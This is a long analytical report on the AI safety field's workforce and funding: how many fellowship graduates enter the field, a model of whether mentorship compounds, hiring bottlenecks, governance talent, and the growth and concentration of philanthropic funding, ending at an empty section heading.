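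Lower retention at the larger programmes probably explains more. The total of 2,000 to 2,500 almost certainly includes SPAR, which could account for 1,000 of it. A student who spends a few hours a week on a remote project has committed much less than someone who moves to Berkeley for three months, and may have years of university left. Neither MATS's figure nor Clay's covers SPAR, since Clay chose only fellowships he thought could lead directly to a job.

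Other graduates already worked in the field and used a fellowship to change topic or employer. They add to the flow of graduates but not to the number of people in the field. No programme seems to publish how many such participants it has. Their share is probably small at MATS and SPAR, which mostly take newcomers, and larger at the residencies.

Funded extensions also delay fellows' entry into the job market. Pivotal's *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* reports that about 70% of recent fellows had continued on extensions of up to six months. A fellow who finishes in September 2026 and takes an extension may not look for a permanent job until spring 2027. While programmes are growing, this delay makes the current year's graduates outnumber the people now starting jobs, but it can't explain a lasting gap.

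The size of the field is uncertain too. In an October 2026 interview published by BlueDot Impact, its chief executive, Dewi Erwan, estimated that two to three thousand people work full-time on making AI go well. This category is broader than McAleese's, and he didn't explain how he reached the estimate. If the field has 2,500 people, then 1,600 newcomers would still expand it by 64% before anyone left, so an undercount explains only part of the mismatch.

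A better headcount may be available soon, because in spring 2026 MATS paid a contractor to list every AI safety organisation and estimate its staff and spending. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026) describes some of the difficulties. The same funder was listed in senior positions at four organisations, so one person could be counted four times. Contractors, including the one doing the research, were not listed at all.

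The following calculation shows how these explanations could fit together. It assumes that half of 2,000 graduates come from part-time programmes and that 12.4% of each group have done a fellowship before. It uses GovAI's 60% retention for the full-time programmes and, because there is no better figure, BlueDot's 25% for the part-time ones. It also assumes that half of those who stay work independently or at a university, as more than half of the MATS extension fellows with full-time safety work did.

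| | Part-time | Full-time | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finish in 2026 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| First fellowship | 876 | 876 | 1,752 |
| Go on to work in AI safety | 219 | 526 | 745 |
| Join the staff of a safety organisation | 110 | 263 | 373 |

The last total is close to the 385 newcomers that the headcounts imply. The match is partly luck, because several inputs are guesses or come from a different kind of programme, and not everyone enters through a fellowship. But it shows that 2,000 graduates a year is compatible with growth of about 25% without any of the published figures being wildly wrong. The assumption about retention at part-time programmes matters most and has the least evidence. If retention there were 50% instead of 25%, the number who go on to work in AI safety would rise from 745 to 964.

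The calculation doesn't explain why so few graduates join an organisation. Some prefer a PhD or independent research, but others can't find a job. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and concluded that organisations have too few senior researchers to supervise juniors, so they hire only people who can work with little guidance, which keeps promising candidates out. If that is right, doubling the number of fellowship places would mostly increase the number of graduates looking for jobs.

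Meanwhile, organisations struggle to fill jobs in operations and programme management. The spring review found that these jobs attract hundreds of applicants but almost none meet the employer's requirements, and that nearly all the fellowships train researchers. Some programmes have started to change this. GovAI added a track in 2026 for people with experience in communications, operations or fundraising, Kairos and Constellation launched a residency for generalists, and MATS added a track for founders and people who want to run training programmes. These places could add more to the workforce than the same number of research places, because the jobs already exist.

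## Mentorship and whether talent compounds

A shortage of supervisors may resolve itself, since some of the juniors now looking for jobs will be able to supervise others in a few years. Talent compounds if each senior researcher trains, on average, more than one replacement before leaving. If the average is exactly one, the number of senior researchers stays constant, and if it is lower, the number falls unless experienced people arrive from other fields.

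### A model of mentors training mentors

Suppose each senior trains m people a year, a share q of those people become mentors T years later, and a share d of seniors leaves each year. The number of seniors, S, then changes at this rate:

S′(t) = q × m × S(t − T) − d × S(t)

The first term is new mentors, which depends on how many seniors there were T years ago, when these people were in training. The second term is departures. If the number of seniors grows steadily at a rate g, it was smaller by a factor of e^(−gT) at that earlier date, and the equation simplifies to

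g + d = q × m × e^(−gT)

The growth rate g has no simple formula, but it can be found by trial and error. The average senior stays for 1/d years, which is ten years if 10% leave each year, and produces qm/d replacements in that time. Talent therefore compounds exactly when qm/d is above one. The delay T affects how fast talent compounds, but not whether it does.

The first row below uses q = 0.3, d = 0.1, m = 1 and T = 3, and each other row changes one of these values. Growth over a full year is slightly higher than g because g is a continuous rate.

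| Inputs | Replacements per senior | g | Growth per year | 100 seniors after ten years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting values | 3 | 0.11 | 12% | 311 |
| T cut to 1 year | 3 | 0.16 | 17% | 478 |
| m doubled to 2 | 6 | 0.21 | 24% | 858 |
| d doubled to 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.05 | 6% | 173 |
| q cut to 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 100 |

These inputs are illustrative. There are partial measurements of m and some indirect evidence about q, but nobody seems to have measured T or d for the whole field.

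For the number of seniors to grow by 25% a year, which is probably about as fast as the field has grown, qm would have to be about 0.63 with the same T and d. That may be easier than it sounds. If 400 mentors shared the roughly 2,000 people expected to finish technical fellowships in 2026, each would have five, and only 13% of those graduates would need to become mentors.

However, m and q aren't independent. A mentor who takes on twice as many people has half as much time for each. If that halves the share who become mentors, growth stays the same.

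### How many people each mentor trains

The best data on m come from MATS. In winter 2023–24, MATS had 63 fellows and 20 mentors, or about three fellows per mentor. The summer 2026 cohort had about 120 fellows and 100 mentors, according to MATS, or 1.2 per mentor. The programme therefore nearly doubled its cohort by finding five times as many mentors, each of whom took on fewer people. (Some mentors run joint projects, so the ratio understates how many fellows each one advises.)

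Over its first four years, MATS trained 446 fellows with just over 100 mentors, an average of about 1.1 fellows per mentor per year. This is close to the model's m = 1. But m is an average over all seniors, including those who never mentor anyone, and many MATS mentors also train people elsewhere.

There is no shortage of people who want to mentor. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd wrote that applications to mentor at MATS were growing 2.2-fold a year, compared with 1.8-fold for applications to be a fellow. He added in the discussion under it that MATS accepted every mentor who applied in summer 2022 but only 27% for winter 2026. Some of those rejected were presumably too inexperienced, or worked on topics that MATS considered less important. Even so, MATS could probably find more mentors among its applicants if it had the money and staff.

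Supervision is harder for employers, who have to supervise a new hire for years. A fellowship mentor supervises someone for 10 or 12 weeks, and the programme's staff handle housing, logistics and much of the project management. In a January 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Kidd said that, among fast-growing organisations, some managers at OpenAI had 10 to 20 people reporting to them and one person on Anthropic's alignment science team had 18.

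Kidd said that team was tripling in size each year and the nonprofit FAR.AI was doubling. When a team triples in a year, at least two-thirds of its members joined within the past year. Organisations growing this fast want people who can soon manage others, and Kidd thinks this is why many applicants with the technical skills still can't get hired.

Mentors' time also matters more than their number. In the 2024 survey of MATS alumni, utilistrutil found that the mentors who gave fellows the least value generally had very little time or were new to mentoring. But 82% of respondents said other fellows were the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, while 72% said the same of mentorship. If fellows learn that much from each other, programmes may train more people per mentor without a proportional drop in quality.

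### Research managers

Programmes can also support mentors with research managers, who keep projects on track, help fellows plan their careers and notice when someone is stuck. This leaves the mentor free to give scientific advice. Research managers are hard to find, according to 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026). The job requires some knowledge of safety research as well as management experience, and most people who know the research want to do it themselves. 80,000 Hours thinks project managers and executive coaches could do the job well even if they aren't great researchers.

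*Why AI safety researchers should consider a contract* describes a typical workload in which one manager looks after five groups for about three months. Each group has a mentor and three or four mentees, so a manager supports 15 to 20 mentees per round, or 45 to 60 a year with three rounds. Supporting 2,000 fellows a year at this level would take 33 to 44 managers. Hiring dozens of managers should be possible, so the shortage of managers looks much easier to fix than the shortage of senior researchers.

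Juniors in the queue could provide part of the solution. *Why AI safety researchers should consider a contract* argues that researchers without a permanent job could gain more from three months as a research manager than from another fellowship, particularly if they already have a first-author paper. They would see how five groups work and meet five mentors who might later recommend them. But their own research would stop, and managing people can be emotionally draining. The comparison is deliberately one-sided, but if the argument is right, such contracts would raise m now and might shorten T for the people who take them.

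MATS was still recruiting managers in autumn 2026 to start in January. MATS's *Research Manager* (2026) asks for two to five years' experience in project management, people management, research, governance or mentoring. The advert is weak evidence of a shortage, since any growing programme would be recruiting. Most of the other evidence comes from Kidd. 80,000 Hours based its article on a conversation with him, though it says other leaders agree, and the piece arguing for contract managers also cites him. Kidd is well placed to see the problem, but his position also gives him a reason to want more applicants.

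### Why few graduates become mentors

The most detailed evidence on q comes from MATS's 23 interviews, which found that employers avoid juniors who need much supervision. John Teichman conducted them, mainly with people who lead teams or programmes, start organisations, or hire for them. He described his findings as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. Interviewees told him that a senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before supervision gets worse, even when there is money to hire more.

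Because a bad hire uses up a lot of senior staff time, employers rely on recommendations from people they trust. Teichman found that having worked directly with a candidate, or hearing from a respected colleague who had, counted for more than credentials, interviews or even publications. Mentors therefore affect who gets hired as well as what fellows learn. In the 2025 survey of MATS alumni, 21 people said a reference from their mentor was one of the ways the programme helped them.

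BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* draws on conversations with more than ten hiring managers in technical research, policy and communications. Their main difficulty was finding people who could lead work independently and who cared deeply about AI risk. Either a few impressive projects or years of professional experience could count as evidence of this, so a strong graduate might not have to wait long to be hired.

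Job adverts also favour experienced people. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* found that 46% of open roles at eight organisations had explicitly senior titles, while only 6% were clearly open to people early in their careers. The rest did not clearly indicate a level. Organisations often fill senior posts through personal contacts without advertising them, so the true proportion of senior jobs may be higher.

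Each employer's caution about training juniors makes sense, but it hurts the field. An organisation that spends a year training a junior pays the whole cost, and a competitor can then hire that person. If every organisation waits for others to train juniors, q falls even though all of them want more senior staff. Large AI companies can afford more training than small nonprofits, but Teichman found that some large, well-established organisations had supervisors available and couldn't use them because of internal headcount limits.

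The spring 2026 review of AI safety hiring found unfilled fellowship places, which suggests that mentors' time isn't the only limit. Unfilled places would be odd if mentors were already fully occupied, though MATS did have a waiting list that summer.

Employers are also becoming more demanding. In 2024, MATS interviewed 31 people for an earlier report, *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*. The report found that the largest AI companies mainly wanted experienced "Iterators", who run experiments within an existing research programme. Organisations with 10 to 30 staff also wanted "Amplifiers", who manage and support other researchers. In the discussion of the report, one of its contributors estimated that each manager allows for 5 to 10 more Iterators.

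In late 2025 Iterators were still the most wanted, but most of the technical organisations Teichman interviewed expected "Connectors", who come up with new research directions, to become more valuable within two years. They also expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years, mainly because AI would do more of it. If they are right, graduates will need better judgement to get hired, which would lower q and lengthen T. Hiring managers' forecasts could easily be wrong, though. Teichman told a reader that MATS hadn't formally checked how well the 2024 report's predictions had held up, but he thought the broad categories were still sound.

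T must vary a lot between people. Kidd said in the Cognitive Revolution interview that the median MATS fellow is 27, about 15% have a PhD and 20% don't yet have a bachelor's degree. A fellow with a PhD might be ready to mentor within a year or two, while an undergraduate could need five or more. Some organisations told Teichman that a three-month fellowship is too short to tell whether someone can work independently or does well only under close supervision.

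MATS could estimate both q and T from its own records. About 157 people had finished the programme by the end of summer 2023. If q is 0.3 and T is three years, about 47 of them should have been mentoring by the end of summer 2026.

### Departures

In the model, a senior leaves only if they stop training people for AI safety, so quitting a particular employer may not count as leaving. Jan Leike, for example, left OpenAI's Superalignment team but stayed in the field, co-leading alignment science at Anthropic. Moves between nonprofits and companies can also leave the number of seniors unchanged, since Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all supply mentors to MATS.

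A move to work on AI capabilities counts as a loss, even if the person stays at the same company. In the 2024 alumni survey, utilistrutil reported three graduates who put themselves in this category, two of whom worked on training Anthropic's models. The survey's statistics put the share at 1.4% because two of the three answered too late to be counted. That figure also leaves out anyone who changed jobs later or didn't answer the survey. The respondents had only recently trained, and senior researchers may leave at a very different rate.

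Others leave before they become senior, which lowers q rather than raising d. One survey respondent had been applying for safety jobs for years and found living on short-term grants too stressful. Another had taken an academic post on a different subject and thought about alignment in their spare time. The queue for jobs can therefore shrink without anyone in it becoming a researcher, as people run out of money or patience.

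Promotion can also reduce mentoring. A senior researcher who founds an organisation may spend the next few years raising money and hiring, and so mentor less, though the organisation may train many more people than they could have alone. The spring review mentions researchers who become leaders out of duty when an organisation can't find anyone else, even if they aren't well suited to it.

### Alumni who build organisations, and the queue behind them

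People who expect talent to compound often point to what MATS alumni have built. For example, a MATS alumnus co-founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and Apollo's researchers now mentor MATS fellows. One survey respondent said that Apollo wouldn't exist without MATS. Another said that the research behind Timaeus, a nonprofit, would probably have happened anyway, but more than a year later. Kidd was one of about five participants in the MATS pilot and later expanded the programme.

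Founders can raise q for people they never train, by creating jobs in which juniors get supervision. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd argued that individual hires can't produce the growth he wants and that training programmes and founders are the main constraint. *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, by a staff member at the funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), goes further, arguing that many people whom large safety organisations are now hiring would do more good by starting or joining organisations that bring others into the field.

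Coefficient Giving's evidence includes surveys and conversations with people who work on AI risk. These people can describe what helped them but can't reliably say whether they would have entered the field without it. Several programmes may also claim credit for the same person, which would make each programme's multiplier look too large.

Some replies to Kidd were sceptical. One critic argued that multipliers are easy to overestimate because it's hard to keep recruits working on the right problem when easier, less useful ones are available. Another, who had helped run recruitment workshops between 2018 and 2020, reported that the participant whose plans had changed most clearly, from little interest in AI safety to wanting to work on it, left a job a few months later to work on capabilities at OpenAI. The former recruiter still thought the workshops had probably done more good than harm.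 The case shows that a programme can increase the wrong kind of work, but it isn't enough to establish how often this happens.

The share of graduates who become good mentors may also fall as programmes expand. One commenter suggested that the first MATS cohorts were full of people who had cared about AI safety for years, and that later cohorts had fewer because most of those people had already attended. Someone who attended the fourth and eighth cohorts remembered fewer outstanding people in the eighth, but also fewer very weak ones. Having fewer outstanding people would matter more for compounding, since they are the most likely to start new lines of research and supervise others.

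Very fast growth can also leave newcomers with too few experienced colleagues to learn from. Even if nobody leaves, a fifth of the people in a field growing by 25% a year are in their first year, and half are if the field is doubling every year. Kidd responds that later-stage programmes and funders can keep their standards high even if many weaker candidates enter at the early stages. That would protect the quality of research, but it would also leave more people waiting in the queue.

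A queue of juniors can form whether the number of mentors is growing steadily or fixed, so it isn't evidence against compounding. For example, if applications to MATS rise 1.8-fold a year and the number of working researchers rises 1.25-fold, applicants per researcher rise by 44% a year.

It also takes time to tell the two cases apart by total headcount. Suppose the field starts with 1,100 people and loses 10% of them each year. In the first case, a fixed number of mentors supplies 385 newcomers every year. In the second, the number of mentors grows with the field, which keeps the field growing at 25% a year.

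| Years from start | Fixed number of mentors | Mentors grow with the field |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,375 | 1,375 |
| 2 | 1,623 | 1,719 |
| 5 | 2,226 | 3,357 |
| 10 | 2,891 | 10,245 |

If the number of mentors stays fixed, the field stops growing at 3,850 people, when departures equal the 385 newcomers. After two years the two cases differ by only about 100 people, much less than the error in any published headcount, so counting mentors would show sooner which case holds.

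The number of mentors at MATS rose about fivefold in two and a half years, though part of that came from recruiting people who were already senior. The supply of mentors is therefore probably not fixed. Whether it keeps growing as fast as the number of graduates depends mostly on how many juniors employers are willing to supervise, and Teichman's interviews suggest that this is now the tighter limit.

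### Experienced people from other fields

In the model, all new mentors come from inside the field. But an experienced machine learning researcher who switches to safety may be able to supervise others within months, with little mentoring. If such people add 10% to the number of seniors each year, growth in the first row of the model rises from 12% to 19% a year, because they replace everyone who leaves.

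Many experienced people seem to want to join the field. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on 25 interviews, 18 of them with experienced professionals who were making substantial efforts to do so. Most of these professionals had volunteered after reading an earlier article on the subject, so the interviews can't show how common such people are. But they show that the field can be short of senior staff while senior people struggle to get in.

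This is partly because employers want both experience and knowledge of AI safety. The spring review found that organisations hiring senior operations staff often have to choose between committed juniors and experienced people with little interest in the field's goals. 80,000 Hours is more optimistic, at least about executives. It thinks someone who has managed and expanded a team of 30 or more could be very useful at a leading safety organisation even without much direct experience of AI.

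Founding an organisation may require more knowledge of the field. One experienced commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* struggled to think of a successful safety organisation without at least one highly experienced co-founder. Another asked whether Apollo had one when it started. The spring review found only anecdotal evidence of a shortage of founders, and pointed out that good founders may exist but lack support.

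### Governance

Governance has several separate pools of talent. US policy jobs usually require living in or near Washington, and EU policy jobs usually require living in Brussels. Some government posts are open only to citizens or people with a security clearance, and some require a law or policy degree. A surplus of graduates in London can't fill these posts, so talent could compound in one capital while another loses senior people.

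The knowledge that mentors pass on is also harder to teach in a fellowship. The people Teichman interviewed for MATS said that many technically strong candidates don't understand how governments work, such as which agencies exist or how a regulation gets made. Policy staff also need to work with people who disagree with them and accept partial wins. Interviewees thought people learned these things mainly through internships and mentorship inside government, and recommended placing fellows in congressional offices, agencies or think tanks. Teichman did fewer interviews on governance than on technical work, so these findings are less certain.

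Selection rates at MATS could reflect a shortage of suitable candidates, a shortage of places, or both. According to MATS, mentors in the policy and strategy track ranked 30 (15%) of the 201 applicants who reached them in summer 2026, compared with 23% in the empirical research track. The spring review suggested that too few applicants met the basic requirements, because at least a few governance fellowships had left places unfilled.

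Governance probably depends more on recruiting experienced outsiders than technical research does. A former legislative aide already knows how a bill passes, and teaching them about AI may take less time than teaching an AI researcher how to work in a legislature. According to the spring review, the scarcest people are experienced political operators and those who understand both the technology and policy.

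However, experience may matter less in governance than employers assume. A grantmaker interviewed for the review argued that advocates rarely find out which of their actions worked, because policy takes years and many other people influence the result. On that view, someone could spend a decade in advocacy and learn how a legislature works, but not which policies reduce the risk. The grantmaker took the job early in their own career, so they had a personal reason to think experience matters less.

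## Philanthropic funding

Outside AI companies and governments, most of the money for AI safety research comes from a few philanthropic funders, and their giving has grown much faster than the workforce. The largest of them expects to commit about six times as much in 2026 as it did in 2024, while McAleese's counts suggest that the workforce grows by about 25% a year.

### From $9 million to over $1 billion a year

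The early figures come from different sources, which counted different things. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the effective altruism movement, put total spending on AI safety at about $9 million in 2017. 80,000 Hours used Open Philanthropy's grants database to estimate that effective altruist donors gave about $40 million in 2019. The philosopher Toby Ord put spending on reducing AI risk in 2020 at between $10 million and $50 million, which is consistent with either growth or a steep fall since 2019.

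Open Philanthropy gave about $46 million in AI safety grants in 2023. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which distributes money from the technology investor Jaan Tallinn, gave about $30 million that year, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants to individuals and new projects, gave about $4 million. Together the three gave about $80 million, twice the 2019 estimate, an average growth rate of 19% a year.

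Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025) has published comparable figures for its AI safety funding from 2024 onward. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In September 2026 it was on track to commit over $1 billion for the year, having committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. These figures exclude its biosecurity grants.

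| Year | Amount | What the figure covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 | $9 million | All spending on AI safety |
| 2019 | $40 million | Effective altruist donors |
| 2020 | $10–50 million | Spending on reducing AI risk |
| 2023 | $46 million | Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants |
| 2024 | $168 million | Coefficient's commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding |
| 2025 | $351 million | Same as 2024 |
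| 2026 | Over $1 billion (expected) | Same as 2024 |

The 2023 and 2024 figures imply growth of 265% in one year, but much of that could come from a change in which grants are counted. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports $46 million in technical AI safety grants in 2024, so security and fieldbuilding made up nearly three-quarters of the $168 million. The 2023 figure was also $46 million, but it included $6.9 million for Epoch AI and $245,000 for MATS, neither of which is purely technical research. The match therefore doesn't show that funding was flat. Without a 2023 total on the newer definition, the true growth rate for that year can't be calculated.

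The definition stays the same from 2024 onwards. Coefficient's commitments grew by 109% in 2025 and will grow by at least 185% in 2026 if they reach $1 billion. That would average 144% a year, a doubling time of about nine months. Technical safety grants grew even faster in 2025, by 241% to $157 million, after Coefficient invited proposals on a list of research topics and simplified its approval process.

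Three annual figures from one funder are a poor basis for predicting the next few years. Even Coefficient couldn't predict its AI giving for 2026. In his March letter, chief executive Alexander Berger warned that it might not rise dramatically that year, because helping to create new organisations takes more staff time per dollar than expanding existing ones. Six months later, Coefficient's AI giving was on course to almost triple.

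Coefficient gives two main reasons for speeding up. Its staff now think that AI powerful enough to transform society may arrive within a few years. They also expect a wave of new donors, and want organisations to be large enough to use that money well when it comes. Organisations take time to hire and plan, so Coefficient thinks a dollar now is worth more to them than a dollar in two years.

AI safety has also become a larger share of Coefficient's giving. Coefficient gave a little over $1 billion to all causes in 2025, about a third of it to AI safety. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reported that it was on track to give $2 billion in 2026. AI safety's share would then be about half.

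### The other funders

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) has the fullest list of who else gives. Manifund is a platform on which people post charitable projects and donors fund them, and it appears in its own list. These are its figures as of November 1, 2026, in millions of dollars:

| Funder | Where the money comes from | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving | Mostly Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | 409 | 1,000 |
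| OpenAI Foundation | Its stake in OpenAI | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Large donors whom it advises | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | Not stated | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | More than a dozen donors | Not given | 100 |
| SFF | Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Several donors | 15 | 40 |
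| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | 10 | 20 |
| BlueDot Impact | Coefficient and others | 0 | 11 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | German investor Jan Beckers | Not given | 10 |
| Manifund | Donors who use the platform | 6 | 8 |
| Transformative AI Fund | Donors to its predecessor, the Long-Term Future Fund, and others | 1 | 4 |
| Total | | 566 | 1,852 |

The totals are about $0.57 billion for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, an increase of 227%. The rise from $9 million in 2017 to the 2025 total works out to 68% a year, though the two figures come from very different methods.

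The 227% increase overstates how fast existing funders are expanding, because about $416 million of the 2026 total comes from five funders with a zero or a blank for 2025. Some of these five were already giving. Astralis, which funds work in Europe and Asia, raised and paid out more than $30 million in its first 18 months, and the foundation behind the GTR fund has made grants since 2023. The combined total for the eight funders with a positive figure in both years rose 154%, from $566 million to $1,436 million.

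Manifund's 2025 figure for Coefficient, $409 million, is higher than Coefficient's own figure of $351 million. Manifund added up the public grants from two Coefficient funds. The "navigating transformative AI" fund made 189 grants worth $324 million. The other fund covers global catastrophic risks more widely and made 43 grants worth $85 million, some of which probably went to work outside AI safety. Using Coefficient's figure would cut the 2025 total to $508 million, but that figure may leave out relevant grants because Coefficient's description of it doesn't mention AI governance, which Coefficient also funds.

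SFF is the only other funder with comparable figures over several years. It gave $33 million in 2023, $41 million in 2024, $35 million in 2025 and $64 million in 2026, an average increase of 25% a year. But Tallinn supplied only $34 million of the 2026 main round, about as much as the whole fund gave in 2025. Nearly all of the increase came from Moskovitz, who joined as a second donor.

Small grants to individuals became scarcer for a time. The Long-Term Future Fund made between 100 and 200 grants a year up to 2024, worth $5 million to $6 million in total, but its public database lists only 20 for 2025. It closed in August 2026 and was replaced by the Transformative AI Fund. BlueDot has since taken over much of the small-grant funding, with 1,276 grants by November 2026 at an average of about $7,200, not counting its newer grants for starting organisations. By comparison, the average Coefficient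 grant in Manifund's 2025 figures was about $1.8 million.

### Why the totals are rough

Some money appears in the table twice because funders give to each other. Coefficient gave BlueDot $25.6 million over three years, and BlueDot makes grants of its own. The Long-Term Future Fund put about $2 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new platform where donors share a panel of evaluators. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund made $2.8 million of its 2026 grants through Manifund, about 40% of what Manifund had distributed by November. Even if all of BlueDot's grants came from Coefficient, these overlaps would add up to about $16 million, less than 1% of the 2026 total. Donors whom Longview advises may also give through other funds on the list, but there is no public record from which to estimate that overlap.

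A bigger problem is that several of the largest 2026 entries are targets or estimates:

- The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which includes biological and cyber defence and the effects of AI on young people as well as model safety. Manifund estimated $250 million for the year. By November the foundation still hadn't published a list of these grants.
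- Longview's $200 million was an aim in hiring materials that it has since taken down.
- Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, plans to give "up to" $100 million, and its interests include animal welfare.
- Astralis had raised more than $60 million for 2026 by August and planned to reach about $100 million.

Replacing the weakest entries with $130 million for OpenAI, $60 million for Astralis, and the 2025 figures for Longview and Macroscopic lowers the total by $370 million to $1.48 billion, still about 2.6 times the 2025 total. These substitutes are deliberately conservative, since Longview expected a substantially bigger year than 2025. The claim that funding more than doubled therefore holds even with the lower figures, but only if Coefficient reaches its $1 billion.

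Funders sometimes don't give what they announce. The Navigation Fund, the foundation of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, announced that it was giving $20 million a year to AI safety. Manifund left it out of the table because it doesn't seem to have given the money. Large gifts to a funder can also take years to become grants. In 2021 the Future of Life Institute received a cryptocurrency donation valued at $665 million, more than all the funders in the table gave in 2025. Its grants for 2025 totaled $7 million.

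Commitments also differ from payments. Coefficient's grants include more than $70 million for Redwood Research over two years and $68 million for Epoch AI over three, all of which can count as money committed in 2026. Suppose that Coefficient pays every grant in two equal instalments, one in the year of the commitment and one in the next:

| Year | Committed | Paid out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | $351 million | $260 million |
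| 2026 | $1,000 million | $676 million |
| 2027, if commitments stay level | $1,000 million | $1,000 million |

In this example, grantees receive about a third less in 2026 than the headline figure, and their income keeps rising in 2027 even though commitments have stopped growing. Longer grants would lengthen the delay. The OpenAI Foundation has a similar gap across all its programmes. By late September it had approved more than $750 million in grant agreements but had paid out just under $200 million.

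### How much depends on one funder

Coefficient accounts for 72% of the money in Manifund's table for 2025 and 54% of what Manifund expects for 2026. Economists often measure concentration by summing the squares of each funder's share. Dividing one by that sum gives the number of equally large funders that would be just as concentrated. For the 13 listed AI safety funders, that number rises from 1.8 in 2025 to a projected 3.0 in 2026.

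The donors on the list are also less separate than they appear. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, fund most of Coefficient's work. He also supplied $29 million of SFF's main round and planned to put about $5 million into the first Lightcone Commons round. Other donors gave Coefficient more than $200 million in 2025, out of a little over $1 billion for all causes. In a conversation published by Stanford PACS (2026), a research centre on philanthropy at Stanford University, Tuna said that more donors were joining all the time. If the couple still provide 80% of Coefficient's money, and the same share of its AI grants, they will account for about $835 million in 2026, or 45% of the table's total.

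Some people who run one fund also advise another. JueYan Zhang, who runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, sits on the advisory board for Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme. The head of the Transformative AI Fund is an evaluator for Lightcone Commons. An applicant rejected by one of these funders may therefore face the same opinions at another.

If Coefficient had cut its AI safety giving by 30% in 2025, the other funders would have had to increase theirs by 78% to make up the difference. After the same cut in 2026, they would need to give 35% more, assuming they meet their targets. Much of this improvement comes from the OpenAI Foundation, but organisations that scrutinise OpenAI may not want its money or be able to get it.

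The concentration of funding matters most to people without contacts. The six funders that Manifund lists as taking general applications expect to give $142 million in 2026, about 8% of the total. Coefficient has open calls for training programmes and for founders of new organisations, but it finds most of its grants through its own research. Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis also mostly choose whom to approach.

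A single dominant funder may have advantages, at least early on. Coefficient gave $250,000 in 2019 to the student project that became MATS, when few other donors would have considered it. It now commits tens of millions of dollars at a time, and approved $10 million for a new institute for mathematicians 12 days after the first conversation. A group of smaller funders would struggle to match that size and speed. But these successes come from Coefficient's own account of its record, and nobody knows which organisations would exist if another funder with different views had been as large.

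Two people's wealth also limits growth. Moskovitz was worth over $12 billion in early 2025. Giving $2 billion a year to all causes would use that up in six years, ignoring investment returns and other donors. If Coefficient's AI safety commitments kept growing at 144% a year, they would reach about $6 billion in 2028 alone. The recent growth rate can't last without new donors, and Coefficient expects them to come mainly from the AI industry.

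### New wealth from AI companies

Berger told Smith that AI wealth could add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both listed on the stock market. He was rounding up a May 2026 calculation by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who estimated that the listings would create about $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Spending 10% of that each year would come to $37 billion, four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends annually. Berger said he had "basically no idea" how much would reach Coefficient, because Anthropic's donors are individuals who will each decide for themselves.

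The $40 billion is for all charitable causes. If 1% went to AI safety, it would add $400 million a year, less than half of what Coefficient expects to commit in 2026. If 5% did, it would add $2 billion a year and more than double the field's philanthropic funding. The estimate also assumes that donors spend quickly. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) quotes a historian of philanthropy who thinks AI donors will feel more urgency than earlier tech donors, few of whom have managed to give away most of their money.

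The three large pools of promised money are all in shares of Anthropic, which is now publicly listed. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the company sold shares at $83 on November 18, 2026, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion, and that they closed at $97.17 the next day and $87.64 on November 23.

The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, a company wholly owned by Anthropic, was announced in October 2026. It holds 5% of Anthropic's shares, worth about $74 billion at $87.64 each, and the board may add 2% each time Anthropic's value rises by half above a baseline. The fund may do little for AI safety. Anthropic said in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) that its safety research would stay inside the business because it also has commercial value. Its example of what the fund might pay for was help for workers who lose out because of AI, and it ruled out using the fund's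 shares for lobbying or political giving.

Anthropic's staff are a more likely source. About half take part in a scheme in which the company matches the shares they pledge to charity, three for one for longer-serving staff and one for one for newer staff. Canelakes cites a TechCrunch estimate that, at $95 a share, their pledges are worth $23 billion and the company's match $53 billion. The match comes in new shares rather than cash, so other shareholders bear the cost. Weinberg reported in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that Anthropic had disclosed the match to prospective investors as a non-cash expense.

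Anthropic's seven founders have also said they will give away 80% of their shares. In *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, Sataua (2026) valued their holdings in October at about $99 billion, based on the latest private price. That made the pledge worth $79 billion, or $112 billion at the listing price. Anthropic's filing describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders haven't decided when to give or to whom.

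### What they have given since the listing

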